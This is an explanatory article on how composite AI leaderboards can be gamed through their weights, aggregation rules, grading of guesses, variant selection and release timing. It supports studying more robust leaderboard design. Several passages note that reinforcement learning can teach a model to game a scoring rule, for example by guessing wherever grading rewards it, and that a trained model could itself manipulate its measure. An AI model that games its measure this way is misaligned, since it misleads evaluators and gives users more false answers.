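# How AI leaderboards that combine many tests can be gamed through their scoring rules

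## What does it mean to learn a leaderboard's scoring rule?

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models. Some leaderboards use a single test, but many combine several tests into one score so that readers don't have to compare a dozen columns. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does this in its Intelligence Index. Operators usually publish how they compute the score, so a developer can study the computation as well as the tests, and can sometimes raise a model's score just by exploiting how it is computed.

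### The parts of an index

An *index* is a single score that fixed rules compute from several tests. Each test that counts is a *component*, and its *weight* is the share of the index that it contributes. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns component scores into an index or a ranking. The simplest is the weighted mean,

$$I = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score on component $i$, $w_i$ is that component's weight, and the weights sum to one. Under this rule an extra point on a component adds exactly $w_i$ points to the index, whatever the other scores are. PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well AI agents can train other models, works this way. Version 1.2 has six components. According to *RSI-Prime* (2026), which used it, the competition mathematics test AIME 2025 carries 24.48% of the index and a writing test, Arena Hard Writing, 9.76%, so a point gained in mathematics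 is worth two and a half points gained in writing.

Other leaderboards use a median or a *mean win rate*, which is the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each component, averaged over components. Unlike a weighted mean, a mean win rate depends on which rivals are on the leaderboard.

*Entry rules* determine which models, variants and results count, for instance whether a developer may test five versions and show only one. A *revision* is a change to an index's components, weights or grading. The *index mechanics* are the weights, aggregation rule, entry rules and revision dates.

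### Three ways the number can rise

In an invented example, an index has three components, and a model scores 60 in mathematics (weight 0.4), 50 in coding (weight 0.4) and 50 on factual questions (weight 0.2). Its index score is 24 + 20 + 10 = 54, and its developer wants 59.

The developer can make the model more capable. If better training raises all three scores by 5 points, the index reaches 59. Scores on tests outside the index should rise too, because the model has improved at the kind of work the index's tests sample.

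A narrower route is *benchmark-specific training*, which means training a model to raise its score on a component, using either that component's items or tasks of the same form. Training on thousands of practice tasks in the exact format of the coding test raises that score from 50 to 62.5, and the index again reaches 59. The model still scores 50 on a coding test with a different format.

The developer can also leave the model's abilities where they are and work on the mechanics:

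- **Guessing.** The factual component is multiple choice with five options, and its grading does not penalise wrong answers. The model has been declining 30 questions in every 100. Told to guess instead, it gets about 6 of them right by luck, which lifts the component to 56 and the index to 55.2. Users of the model now get 24 more wrong answers per 100 questions.
- **Timing.** The operator has announced a revision that will move 0.15 of the weight from coding to mathematics, where this model is stronger. A launch after the revision gives 0.55 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 56.7. (Rivals' numbers move as well, so the effect on rank depends on them.)
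- **Variants.** The developer tests ten variants of equal ability and publishes the best result. If chance alone moves the index with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten lies on average about 2.3 points above the mean. That makes 59.

The leaderboard shows 59 in all three cases. Only the first model is better on every test, and in the last case the winning variant would, on average, lose the 2.3 points if it were tested again.

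The numbers are invented, but a recalculation on real data shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a model's rank. Chatbot Arena, whose operator is now called Arena (formerly LMArena), asks people to choose between two models' answers and computes ratings from the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recomputed such ratings after adding ten copies of whichever rival most helped a given model. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though its answers had not changed. Others of similar rank moved much less, and the copies existed only in the recalculation.

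### Why this is not the same as leaked test items

Discussions of leaderboard gaming mostly concern contamination, which occurs when test items leak into training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls training on benchmark data the most direct form of benchmark gaming. A leak inflates a model's score on a component test because the model answers the leaked items better than its ability would allow. Using fresh items removes the advantage.

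Fresh questions don't stop scores from rising through the index's mechanics. Even if every question is secret and newly written, the index can still reward guessing, a model's score can still depend on the week it launches, and one of ten variants will still be the luckiest. An evaluator can check for a leak by changing the questions under the same scoring rule, and for a rise through the mechanics by changing the rule and keeping the questions.

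In practice the two mix, since published weights tell a developer which component most repays special training.

### Who, or what, does the learning

"Learning the rule" means something different for each kind of optimizer. A developer can simply read it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a lab that faces a published linear score and divides its effort among activities such as pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning. If $w$ is the list of weights, $A$ records how much each activity raises each test item and $C$ records what effort costs, the lab's best choice is

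$$a^* = C^{-1}A^\top w$$

Developers put their effort into whatever raises the weighted score most for the money they spend. Ability enters the formula only through the test items that happen to measure it.

Developers calculate differently when rank matters more than score. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models each developer as maximising its weighted rate of wins against rivals, minus the cost of investment. If the chance of winning follows the usual S-shaped curve, a gain raises that chance most in a category where the developer and a rival are nearly level, and little where one is far ahead.

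A model can learn an index's scoring rule through training without reading the rule or knowing that the index exists. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters towards outputs that earned more reward. If the reward is an index score, it reflects the index's weights and grading, so a habit such as guessing will grow wherever the grading rewards it. Using an index as the reward is no longer far-fetched, because developers now train models to train models. *RSI-Prime* fine-tuned GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to do this and measured the result with PostTrainBench's weighted mean. The model learned from examples, so the index was used for evaluation and not as a reward. Even so, *RSI-Prime* discloses that the training corpus contained material related to HumanEval, one of the index's six components.

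The remaining optimizer is an automated search over settings, a program that tries many prompts, tools or retry limits and keeps those that score higher. *Bad Genius* (2026) studies searches over harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. Its method, CHASE, implements the check described above. It reruns each candidate harness on altered benchmarks that change the protocol but keep every task the same. Any gain that disappears in these reruns came from the protocol, so CHASE limits how much of the gain may disappear. Nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance, so one part of the system keeps searching for new alterations and adds the valid ones to an archive.

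### When a response to the index is welcome

Paying attention to the scoring rule is not an abuse in itself. An index that nobody responded to would be a poor guide for research. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls influential benchmarks coordination devices, because a lasting benchmark defines what counts as progress and gives other researchers a direction. A developer who notices that coding carries 40% of an index and then builds a model that is actually better at coding has done what the designer hoped.

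Haupt and colleagues make this the whole purpose of the weights. Their designer knows that the lab will respond and chooses weights to steer it. For a single item the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{x}{x + r\sigma}\,u$$

where $u$ is the social value of a point on the item, $x$ measures how readily effort improves it, $\sigma$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the lab's dislike of risk. Valuable items deserve weight, but less of it when luck drives the score.

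Equal weights also influence how labs train their models, even if nobody intends this. For a set of small, 4-billion-parameter models, Haupt and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to raise scores on half of the items they examined, while reinforcement learning was cheapest for a third and pretraining for 14%. A plain average over those items would therefore encourage labs to focus on supervised fine-tuning.

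### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original claim, made in 1975, was narrower: statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the idea into four mechanisms, and the contrast between two of them matters most for an index.

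A leaderboard can overstate how good its winner is even when every developer is honest and enters only one model. If the measure is the true goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, then picking the highest $M$ favors high noise as well as high $G$, so the winner is on average less good than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional and point out that it affects every inexact measure.

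The other mechanism, which they call adversarial, involves an agent that has its own goals and uses its knowledge of how the measure works to pursue them. The developer with ten variants is an example. The scores are as noisy as in the honest case, but the developer takes advantage of the noise by choosing the variant that scores highest. An operator can estimate ordinary noise and publish an error bar, but an error bar computed for one honest entry understates the luck in the best of ten.

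In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove, within their formal model, that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the measure and the goal. The strong form is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare.

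A trained model could in principle be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left that case out, saying that the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their measure, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

### What a high rank earns

This effort makes sense only if a high rank is valuable, and the press and investors do pay attention to rankings. Google's Gemini 3 took first place on LMArena soon after its release on 18 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wall Street analysts were speaking of a new leader in the AI race. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose nearly 7% the next day before closing 3% up, at a record. However, the bank economists quoted in The Nightly's *Google roars back* attributed the rise to "rave reviews", not the ranking.

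News coverage of AI companies' stock market listings also mentions their leaderboard ranks. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* reported that MiniMax's M2 model had placed in the global top five on Artificial Analysis's list and first among open-source models. SiliconANGLE (2025), covering Z.ai's share offering, mentioned its model's sixth place on an LMArena ranking for web development. First place among open-source models is a prize in its own right, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) builds its theory on such prizes. It assumes that a producer values first place on each of several overlapping leaderboards and gets nothing for second, and the news coverage makes that assumption reasonable. Investors have also put 150 million dollars into LMArena itself, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7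 Billion in New Funding Round*.

The evidence on users is harder to interpret. In August 2025 Google released an image model nicknamed Nano Banana. It led LMArena's image-editing ranking by 171 points, and 9to5Google (2025) reported that more than 10 million of its users were new to the Gemini app. Two weeks after launch the app had gained 23 million users, according to 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app*. But the model was also fun to use and spread widely online, so these figures don't show how many users the ranking attracted. MiniMax, in its draft listing document, advertises its video model's "competitive results on global benchmarks", but attributes its growth in monthly users to the user experience and good ratings of its character-chat app and to the release of its video platform.

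Broader studies disagree about whether models that perform better are used more. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* relies on work published in 2024 for its claim that rank correlates with commercial adoption. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only weak to very weak correlations between models' popularity on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and their measured performance. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. The participants were recruited through one university and personal contacts, so the results can't be generalized to the market, and the peers may have based their advice on rankings.

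Usage data suggest that ranking first does not win a model the whole market. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter and on Microsoft's cloud. They found frequent turnover among the leading models, with none dominant across all uses. An earlier study of OpenRouter, Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), found that a new model gains users fast and that its usage settles within weeks. If rankings sway those early users, a high rank at launch is probably worth more than the same rank three months later, so developers have a reason to care about the date of a revision.

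## What is it worth to know the weights?

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted mean with public weights. Version 5.0.1, in force since November 2026, has nine components in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the index. The weights and task counts below come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column shows each component's weight divided by its number of tasks, which is how much a model gains in the index by earning full marks on one more task in every attempt.

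| Category | Component | What it tests | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | 91 | (uses a rating) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
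| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on the command line | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research work on the command line | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 10% accuracy, 5% avoiding false answers | 3,000 | 0.003 (accuracy only) |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

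### The price of a point

Ten more points on FrontierCode add 1.5 points to the index, and ten more on GDP.pdf add 0.5. AA-Briefcase is scored with an Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two competitors predicts how often one beats the other. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score with (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 index points. Part of the rating depends on which model's files look more professional, and a developer can train for that directly.

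These numbers are small, but the leading models are close together. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took first place on an earlier version of the index with 57 points, and the next four models had 53, 51, 51 and 50, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. An extra 1.5 points would have lifted the fifth model to third.

The amount a single task adds to the overall score varies far more than the component weights do. One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions, although the two components have equal weight. That doesn't make CritPt an easy way to raise the score, because its hard subset leaves out the 30 problems that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts.

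A developer who knows only a component's weight can't tell how much an improvement would raise the index, because that also depends on how the component is graded. GDP.pdf gives credit for an attempt only if the answer meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria per task. Suppose a model meets each criterion with the same probability, independently of the others. Raising that probability from 90% to 95% raises the component score from about 25 to 51 and the index by 1.3 points. Raising it from 60% to 65% adds about 0.01 points to the index.

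A real upgrade shows where the points come from. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 index points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the main changes. At the weights of version 5.0.1, a gain of 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be worth 1.9 index points, about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase 0.7, and 9 points on AutomationBench-AA 0.45. On AA-Omniscience, 4 points of accuracy would be worth 0.4. The largest item on the list would be a drop in the model's hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, worth 2.05. (The index had other weights in September, and AA-Omniscience has since changed its questions, so this is a repricing and not the actual breakdown of the 6 points.)

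### When a guess pays

The hallucination rate counts how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$h = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a model that attempts every question and gives no partial answers has a rate of 100% whether it gets half the questions wrong or one in a hundred.

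Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and has a 50% chance of guessing right on each of the rest. If it always guesses, it gets 7 index points for its 70% accuracy and none for its 100% hallucination rate. If it always declines when it doesn't know, it gets 4 points for its 40% accuracy and the full 5 for its hallucination rate of zero. Declining therefore raises its total from 7 points to 9, even though its knowledge is the same.

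The best policy lies between these two. Let $d$ be the share of questions the model does not know, $g$ the share of all questions on which it guesses, and $q$ the chance that a guess is right. The component then contributes

$$10\,(1-d+gq) + 5\left(1-\frac{g(1-q)}{d-gq}\right)$$

index points. Starting from full abstention, a small amount of guessing raises this sum only if $10q > 5(1-q)/d$, which rearranges to

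$$q > \frac{1}{1+2d}$$

With $d = 0.6$ the threshold is about 45%, so the model in the example should make a few of its 50% guesses, but not many, because each right guess shrinks the pool of non-correct answers and makes the wrong ones count for more. It scores highest, at 9.05 points, by guessing on about a sixth of the questions it doesn't know, though abstaining on all of them scores almost as well.

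The threshold for guessing is higher for models that can answer more questions. A model that can't answer 90% of the questions without guessing gains from a first guess with a 36% chance of being right, while one that can't answer 30% needs a chance above 62%. Only the 2:1 ratio between the weights on accuracy and the hallucination rate affects these thresholds, not the size of the weights. The index already had that ratio in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy 8% and the hallucination rate 4%.

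Artificial Analysis also publishes a Net Score for the same test, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Guessing raises the Net Score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, no matter how much the model knows. Both versions of the example model get a Net Score of 40, so a developer who looked only at that number would see no reason to prefer the cautious one.

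The effect is visible among current models. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a Net Score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a Net Score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply an accuracy of about 59%. At the index's weights, Carbon earns about 10.3 points from this component and Fable about 8.4, although Fable gets more questions right.

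### Is this gaming?

The reward for declining to answer is deliberate. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced the test that grading without a penalty for errors gives models, and the labs that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same criticism of most scoreboards and compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts, but under the Intelligence Index's formula it would earn 2.5 points and the newer model 5.5.

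A developer that teaches a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge has done what the leaderboard's designers hoped, even if it only wanted the points, and users get fewer false answers. The developer is gaming the leaderboard if the model is cautious only on questions that look like the test.

The index gives developers a reason to train that narrower habit. HLE-Diamond, in the same category, has 1,000 questions, 500 of them on knowledge, and its score counts only right answers. Models are asked for a confidence estimate, but it doesn't affect the score. If a model declines 300 of the knowledge questions that it had a one-in-ten chance of getting right, it loses about 30 right answers, or 0.3 index points. A model therefore gets the highest index score by declining doubtful questions in AA-Omniscience's format and guessing in HLE-Diamond's, an odd behavior that Artificial Analysis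 is unlikely to want.

There is also a crude exploit, which is to refuse every question. A program that does this has zero accuracy and a zero hallucination rate, so it gets 5 index points even if it knows nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the original test, found that only three frontier models had a positive score on its main measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also reported that GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate. At today's index weights, those results would be worth 4.85 points, slightly less than total refusal. No developer of a leading model would give up its accuracy for this, but the trade might be attractive for a weak model. Thinking Machines' small Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the index, so 5 points would be a quarter of its total.

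Developers have cut their models' hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the test in November 2025 but a hallucination rate of 88%. Its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose, so that model did more than decline to answer more often. These changes fit the index's incentives, but they also fit the simpler explanation that customers dislike invented facts. Measuring how often the same models guess on other factual tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

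### How a lab responds to weights

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of this kind of incentive, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer sees only a noisy measure of the results. If the employer pays generously for one measure, the employee has a reason to neglect work that matters but is hard to measure. One of their examples was a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so has less reason to encourage curiosity.

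Haupt and colleagues put an AI lab in the employee's place and a benchmark designer in the employer's. With $A$ (the effect of each activity on each item) and $C$ (the cost of effort) as before, efforts $a$ produce the scores $y = Aa + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Effort costs $\tfrac12 a^\top C a$, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Given the published weights $w$, the lab maximises

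$$w^\top A a - \tfrac12 a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma w$$

The terms are the expected index score, the cost of effort and a deduction for risk, which grows with the lab's dislike of risk, $r$. The lab increases each activity until the next unit costs as much as it adds to the score, which gives $a^* = C^{-1}A^\top w$. The risk term does not contain $a$, so for given weights, noise makes taking part less attractive to the lab but does not change what it does.

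This formula gives one estimate of how much knowing the weights helps. Suppose the nine components of the Intelligence Index are equally easy to improve, each needs separate work, and a developer has a fixed amount of effort to spend. If the developer follows the weights, putting three times as much effort into a 15% component as into a 5% one, it gains only about 6% more index points than if it divides its effort equally. Knowing which components are easy to improve can matter much more. A 5% component deserves as much effort as a 15% one if the same improvement takes a third as much work.

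The designer anticipates the lab's response. Substituting the lab's effort into the expected scores gives $Mw$, where $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$. An entry of $M$ shows how much one item's score rises when the designer puts more weight on another item. If $u$ lists the social value of a point on each item, the designer maximises the value of the improvement minus the lab's costs and risk:

$$u^\top M w - \tfrac12 w^\top M w - \tfrac{r}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma w$$

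Setting the derivative to zero gives $(M + r\Sigma)w = Mu$, so the best weights are

$$w^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M u$$

If there is no noise, or the lab is indifferent to risk, this reduces to $w^* = u$ whenever $M$ is invertible. Each item's weight should then equal its value, however easy the item is to improve. Ease of improvement affects the weights only because noise makes incentives risky for a lab that is averse to risk.

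An invented example with two items shows what the matrix adds to the single-item formula. The first item tests coding and has a social value of 1. The second tests trivia and has a value of 0. A unit of coding practice raises the coding score by 2 and, because it also improves general reading, the trivia score by 1. A unit of memorising raises only trivia, by 1. With $C$ and $r\Sigma$ both equal to the identity matrix,

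$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^* = \begin{pmatrix} 8/11 \\ 2/11 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.73 \\ 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The designer gives the worthless trivia item some weight because it is a second measure of the lab's coding practice, with its own noise. Spreading the weight over both measures reduces the lab's risk. The lab responds with 1.64 units of coding practice and 0.18 units of memorising, and the designer accepts the small waste on memorising. If coding practice had no effect on trivia, the designer would give the trivia item no weight.

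Real labs care about rank as well as score, so Haupt and colleagues also solve a version in which two equal labs compete and the higher score wins a larger prize. The labs divide their effort in the same proportions as before, and the gap between the prizes determines only how hard they work. The designer's formula keeps the same form, but $r$ is replaced by a new number that becomes negative when the prize gap is large. The best weights then move towards noisier items, because luck dampens the competition and keeps both labs from putting too much effort into it. This reverses the usual advice to give noisy items less weight. The reversal holds only when the competition has a stable outcome, which requires enough luck relative to the size of the prize.

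### The audit of existing test items

Haupt and colleagues then looked at real items from OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. They estimated the items' value, ease of improvement and noise separately, to find items that look weak on each. They did not compute a full set of optimal weights.

For social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, matched test items to types of work. When it considered what an AI would need in order to do each task alone, only 6% of the weighted matches were to work where employees welcomed both automation and AI assistance, while 27% to 29% were to work where they wanted little or no AI.

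For each of the 52 mathematics items in a sample of 317, some general-knowledge item did at least as well on both measures of value and better on one. This result depends on whose wishes count. The survey leaves out scientists who need mathematics from AI, as well as consumers and students, and Haupt and colleagues do not present it as a full account of social value. The ranking of items also depends on which model is the judge. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the old one for automation and 0.50 for assistance. The mathematics result still held when two people labelled a subset of 28 items by hand.

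To estimate noise, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seeds. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, varied far more between runs than scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After a correction for difficulty, HellaSwag still had about three times as much noise as MMLU. A likely reason is that HellaSwag's creators chose wrong answers that weak models rate as plausible, so a small change in the model can change its answer. Both this model and the 4-billion-parameter models in the cost estimates are very small by current standards, and nobody outside the labs can repeat this work on frontier models.

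The cost estimates need the most caution. The median cost of raising the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1 was $8,500 for items where supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest route and $250,000 for items where pretraining was. But the fine-tuning price covers only having another model write the examples, while the prices of pretraining and reinforcement learning cover computation. The estimates also extrapolate far beyond the data. For one of the cheaper items in the audit, the estimate for a 10% improvement is $385 of fine-tuning. At the assumed price of 0.02 cents per example, that is about 1.9 million examples, nearly four times as many as in the pool the models' creators drew on.

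### Scores that rise without ability

A more basic weakness of the model is that the designer's goal includes the social value of higher *item scores*, $u^\top M w$, but has no term for whether an improvement carries over to other work. A point gained by drilling the test's format therefore counts as much as one gained by making the AI more capable.

To see how much this can matter, take one item with a social value of 1, whose score a lab can raise in two equally costly ways. A unit of real training adds 1 point to the score and 1 to the ability behind it. A unit of format drill adds 3 points to the score and nothing to ability. Here $M = 1^2 + 3^2 = 10$, and with $r\Sigma = 1$ the formula recommends a weight of 10/11. The lab responds mostly with drill. The score rises by 9.1 and ability by 0.9, while the effort costs 4.1, more than four times what society gains. The item receives a high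 weight because drill makes it look easy to improve.

The algebra can accommodate the objection. Let $B$ record how much each activity raises the abilities that the items stand for, and let $u$ be the value of those abilities. The same derivation then gives

$$w^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} A C^{-1} B^\top u$$

In the example, the best weight falls from 10/11 to 1/11. Haupt and colleagues' $u$ gives each item one value, but the score on an item can rise through pretraining that carries over or through drilling that doesn't. They could reply that a designer should give a low value to items that invite drilling, but to choose the right value the designer would have to know $B$, which the audit does not estimate.

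One detail of the audit suggests that the problem is real. All the fine-tuning examples behind the cost estimates were mathematics problems, yet fine-tuning came out as the cheapest way to improve an MMLU question on theories of public relations. This is unlikely to be chance, because the question ranked about 1,500th of nearly 15,000 by cost, and its rank moved little when the researchers resampled the data. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning. But mathematics problems don't teach public relations, and it seems more likely that the model mainly became better at answering test questions. Testing the same models on the same knowledge in a different format, such as short written answers, would show how much of the gain carries over.

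## Which ways of combining scores are hardest to rig?

When an index uses a weighted mean, a large gain on one component can make up for poor results on the others, and no choice of weights removes this weakness. An operator can choose a different aggregation rule instead. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses a method from the study of elections to calculate how much more work a developer would have to do to reach first place under each of four common rules.

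### Components as voters

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It can be applied to a leaderboard by treating each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. A coding test's ballot, for example, is its ranking of the models by score, and the leaderboard's aggregation rule serves as the election rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the average score with rules from social choice theory.

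In shift bribery, a problem studied by theorists, an outsider pays voters to move a favorite candidate up their rankings while the other candidates stay in the same order. Training a model for one of a leaderboard's tests has the same effect on that test's ranking, because it moves the developer's model up and leaves its rivals in the same order. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* assumes that this training costs the same however far the model climbs, so the developer may as well train it to rank first.

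*Instance-level robustness*, the paper's term, is the smallest number of components that a developer must train on to bring a given model (the target) to first place. A tie for first place counts, and the current leader has a robustness of zero.

### The cost under four rules

In a hypothetical index with five equally weighted components, the leading model scores 0.80 on every component and the runner-up scores 0.79. A third model, the target, scores 0.78 on four components and 0.20 on the fifth. Training the target on a component raises its score on that component to 1.

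Under the arithmetic mean, the developer needs only to close the gap in total score. Let $m$ be the number of components, $\Delta$ the leader's advantage in mean score, and $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ the gains that training can bring, from largest to smallest. The rigging cost is

$$k_{\text{mean}} = \min\{k : G_{(1)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\Delta\}$$

so the best plan is to start with the component that has the most room for improvement. The target's mean is 0.664, which is 0.136 below the leader's, and it needs a total gain of 5 × 0.136 = 0.68. Training on the weak component brings 0.80. The cost is therefore 1, and the target takes first place with a mean of 0.824 while still losing to both rivals on four components out of five.

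If the weights differ, the developer ranks the components by weight times gain. At the Artificial Analysis index's current weights, a model seven points behind the leader could catch up by gaining 47 points on one component weighted at 15%.

A median can't be moved by one huge gain. Let $\tau$ be the highest median among the rivals and $N$ the number of components on which the target already scores at least $\tau$. The target's median reaches $\tau$ once half of its component scores do, which gives

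$$k_{\text{median}} = \max(0,\ \lceil m/2 \rceil - N)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. (For an even number of components, the paper takes the higher of the two middle scores as the median. If training can't lift enough components to $\tau$, the target can't win at all.) In the example $\tau$ is 0.80 and the target reaches it nowhere, so the cost is 3.

Pairwise majority compares models two at a time. A model takes first place if, against each rival separately, it does at least as well on at least half of the components. Let $L(A)$ be the set of components on which rival $A$ currently beats the target. The developer needs the smallest set $S$ of components for which

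$$|S \cap L(A)| \ \ge\ \lceil m/2 \rceil - (m - |L(A)|) \quad \text{for every rival } A$$

The right-hand side is the number of extra components the target needs against $A$. Both rivals beat the target on all five components, so the cost is again 3.

Under mean win rate, training on a component $D$ has two effects. The target's win rate on $D$ goes up, and the win rate of any rival it overtakes goes down. Let $q_D(A)$ be the sum of these two changes for rival $A$, and $\Delta_{\text{win}}(A)$ the amount by which $A$'s mean win rate exceeds the target's. The developer needs the smallest set $S$ with

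$$\sum_{D \in S} q_D(A) \ \ge\ m\,\Delta_{\text{win}}(A) \quad \text{for every rival } A$$

The paper counts each model as matching itself, which doesn't affect the ranking. The leader then has a win rate of 1 on every component and the target has 1/3, so the target trails by a total of 5 × 2/3 = 10/3. Each component the target trains on raises its own win rate there by 2/3 and lowers the leader's by 1/3, which closes the gap by 1. Training on three components would close the gap by only 3, so the target has to train on four.

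The mean is easy to rig because a trained score of 1 exceeds the leader's 0.80, and the surplus offsets losses on other components. Mean win rate allows hardly any surplus, because a model can at best beat every other model on a component, and a leader that loses a component to the target still beats everyone else on it. If one of $n$ models is first on every component and the target is last on every component, rigging takes perfect scores on $m(1 - 1/n)$ of the $m$ components, rounded up. In the example, that number would fall to 3 if the runner-up left the leaderboard, and rise to all 5 if four models stood between the leader and the target. Under the median and pairwise majority, perfect scores on half of the components are always enough, however many rivals there are.

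### Does computational difficulty protect an index?

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also proves that finding the cheapest set of components to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of components grows. Under the arithmetic mean with equal training costs, the developer can find that set by sorting a list. The proof for mean win rate uses Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it and produces the same ranking as mean win rate when there are no ties.

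This is weak protection because the result concerns the worst case for large problems, and real indices are small. Nine components can form only 511 sets, which a laptop could check in an instant. The paper's whole analysis, including exact rigging costs for more than 4,500 models, took less than two hours on a MacBook. The developer also doesn't need to find the cheapest set. With equal training costs, a known fast algorithm for Borda count finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one. If 4 components are enough, it finds a set of at most 7.

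NP-hardness could therefore slow a developer down only if the index has a great many components and the developer needs the exact minimum. A high rigging cost protects an index better, because training on more components costs more and is easier to detect.

### Rigging costs on real scores

The experiments in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* use published scores from two leaderboards. The scores from HELM, Stanford University's project for evaluating language models, cover 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Those from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard cover 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Each subject or task counts as a component. The experiments treat each model in turn as the target and assume that training raises its score on a component to 1.

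| Aggregation rule | MMLU: median rigging cost | MMLU: models that need at most 5 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard: median rigging cost | BIG-Bench Hard: models that need at most 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 14% | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9% | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 5% | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 5% | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

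For a typical model, mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig. The figures for pairwise majority are half of the components, rounded up, which is the most this rule can require.

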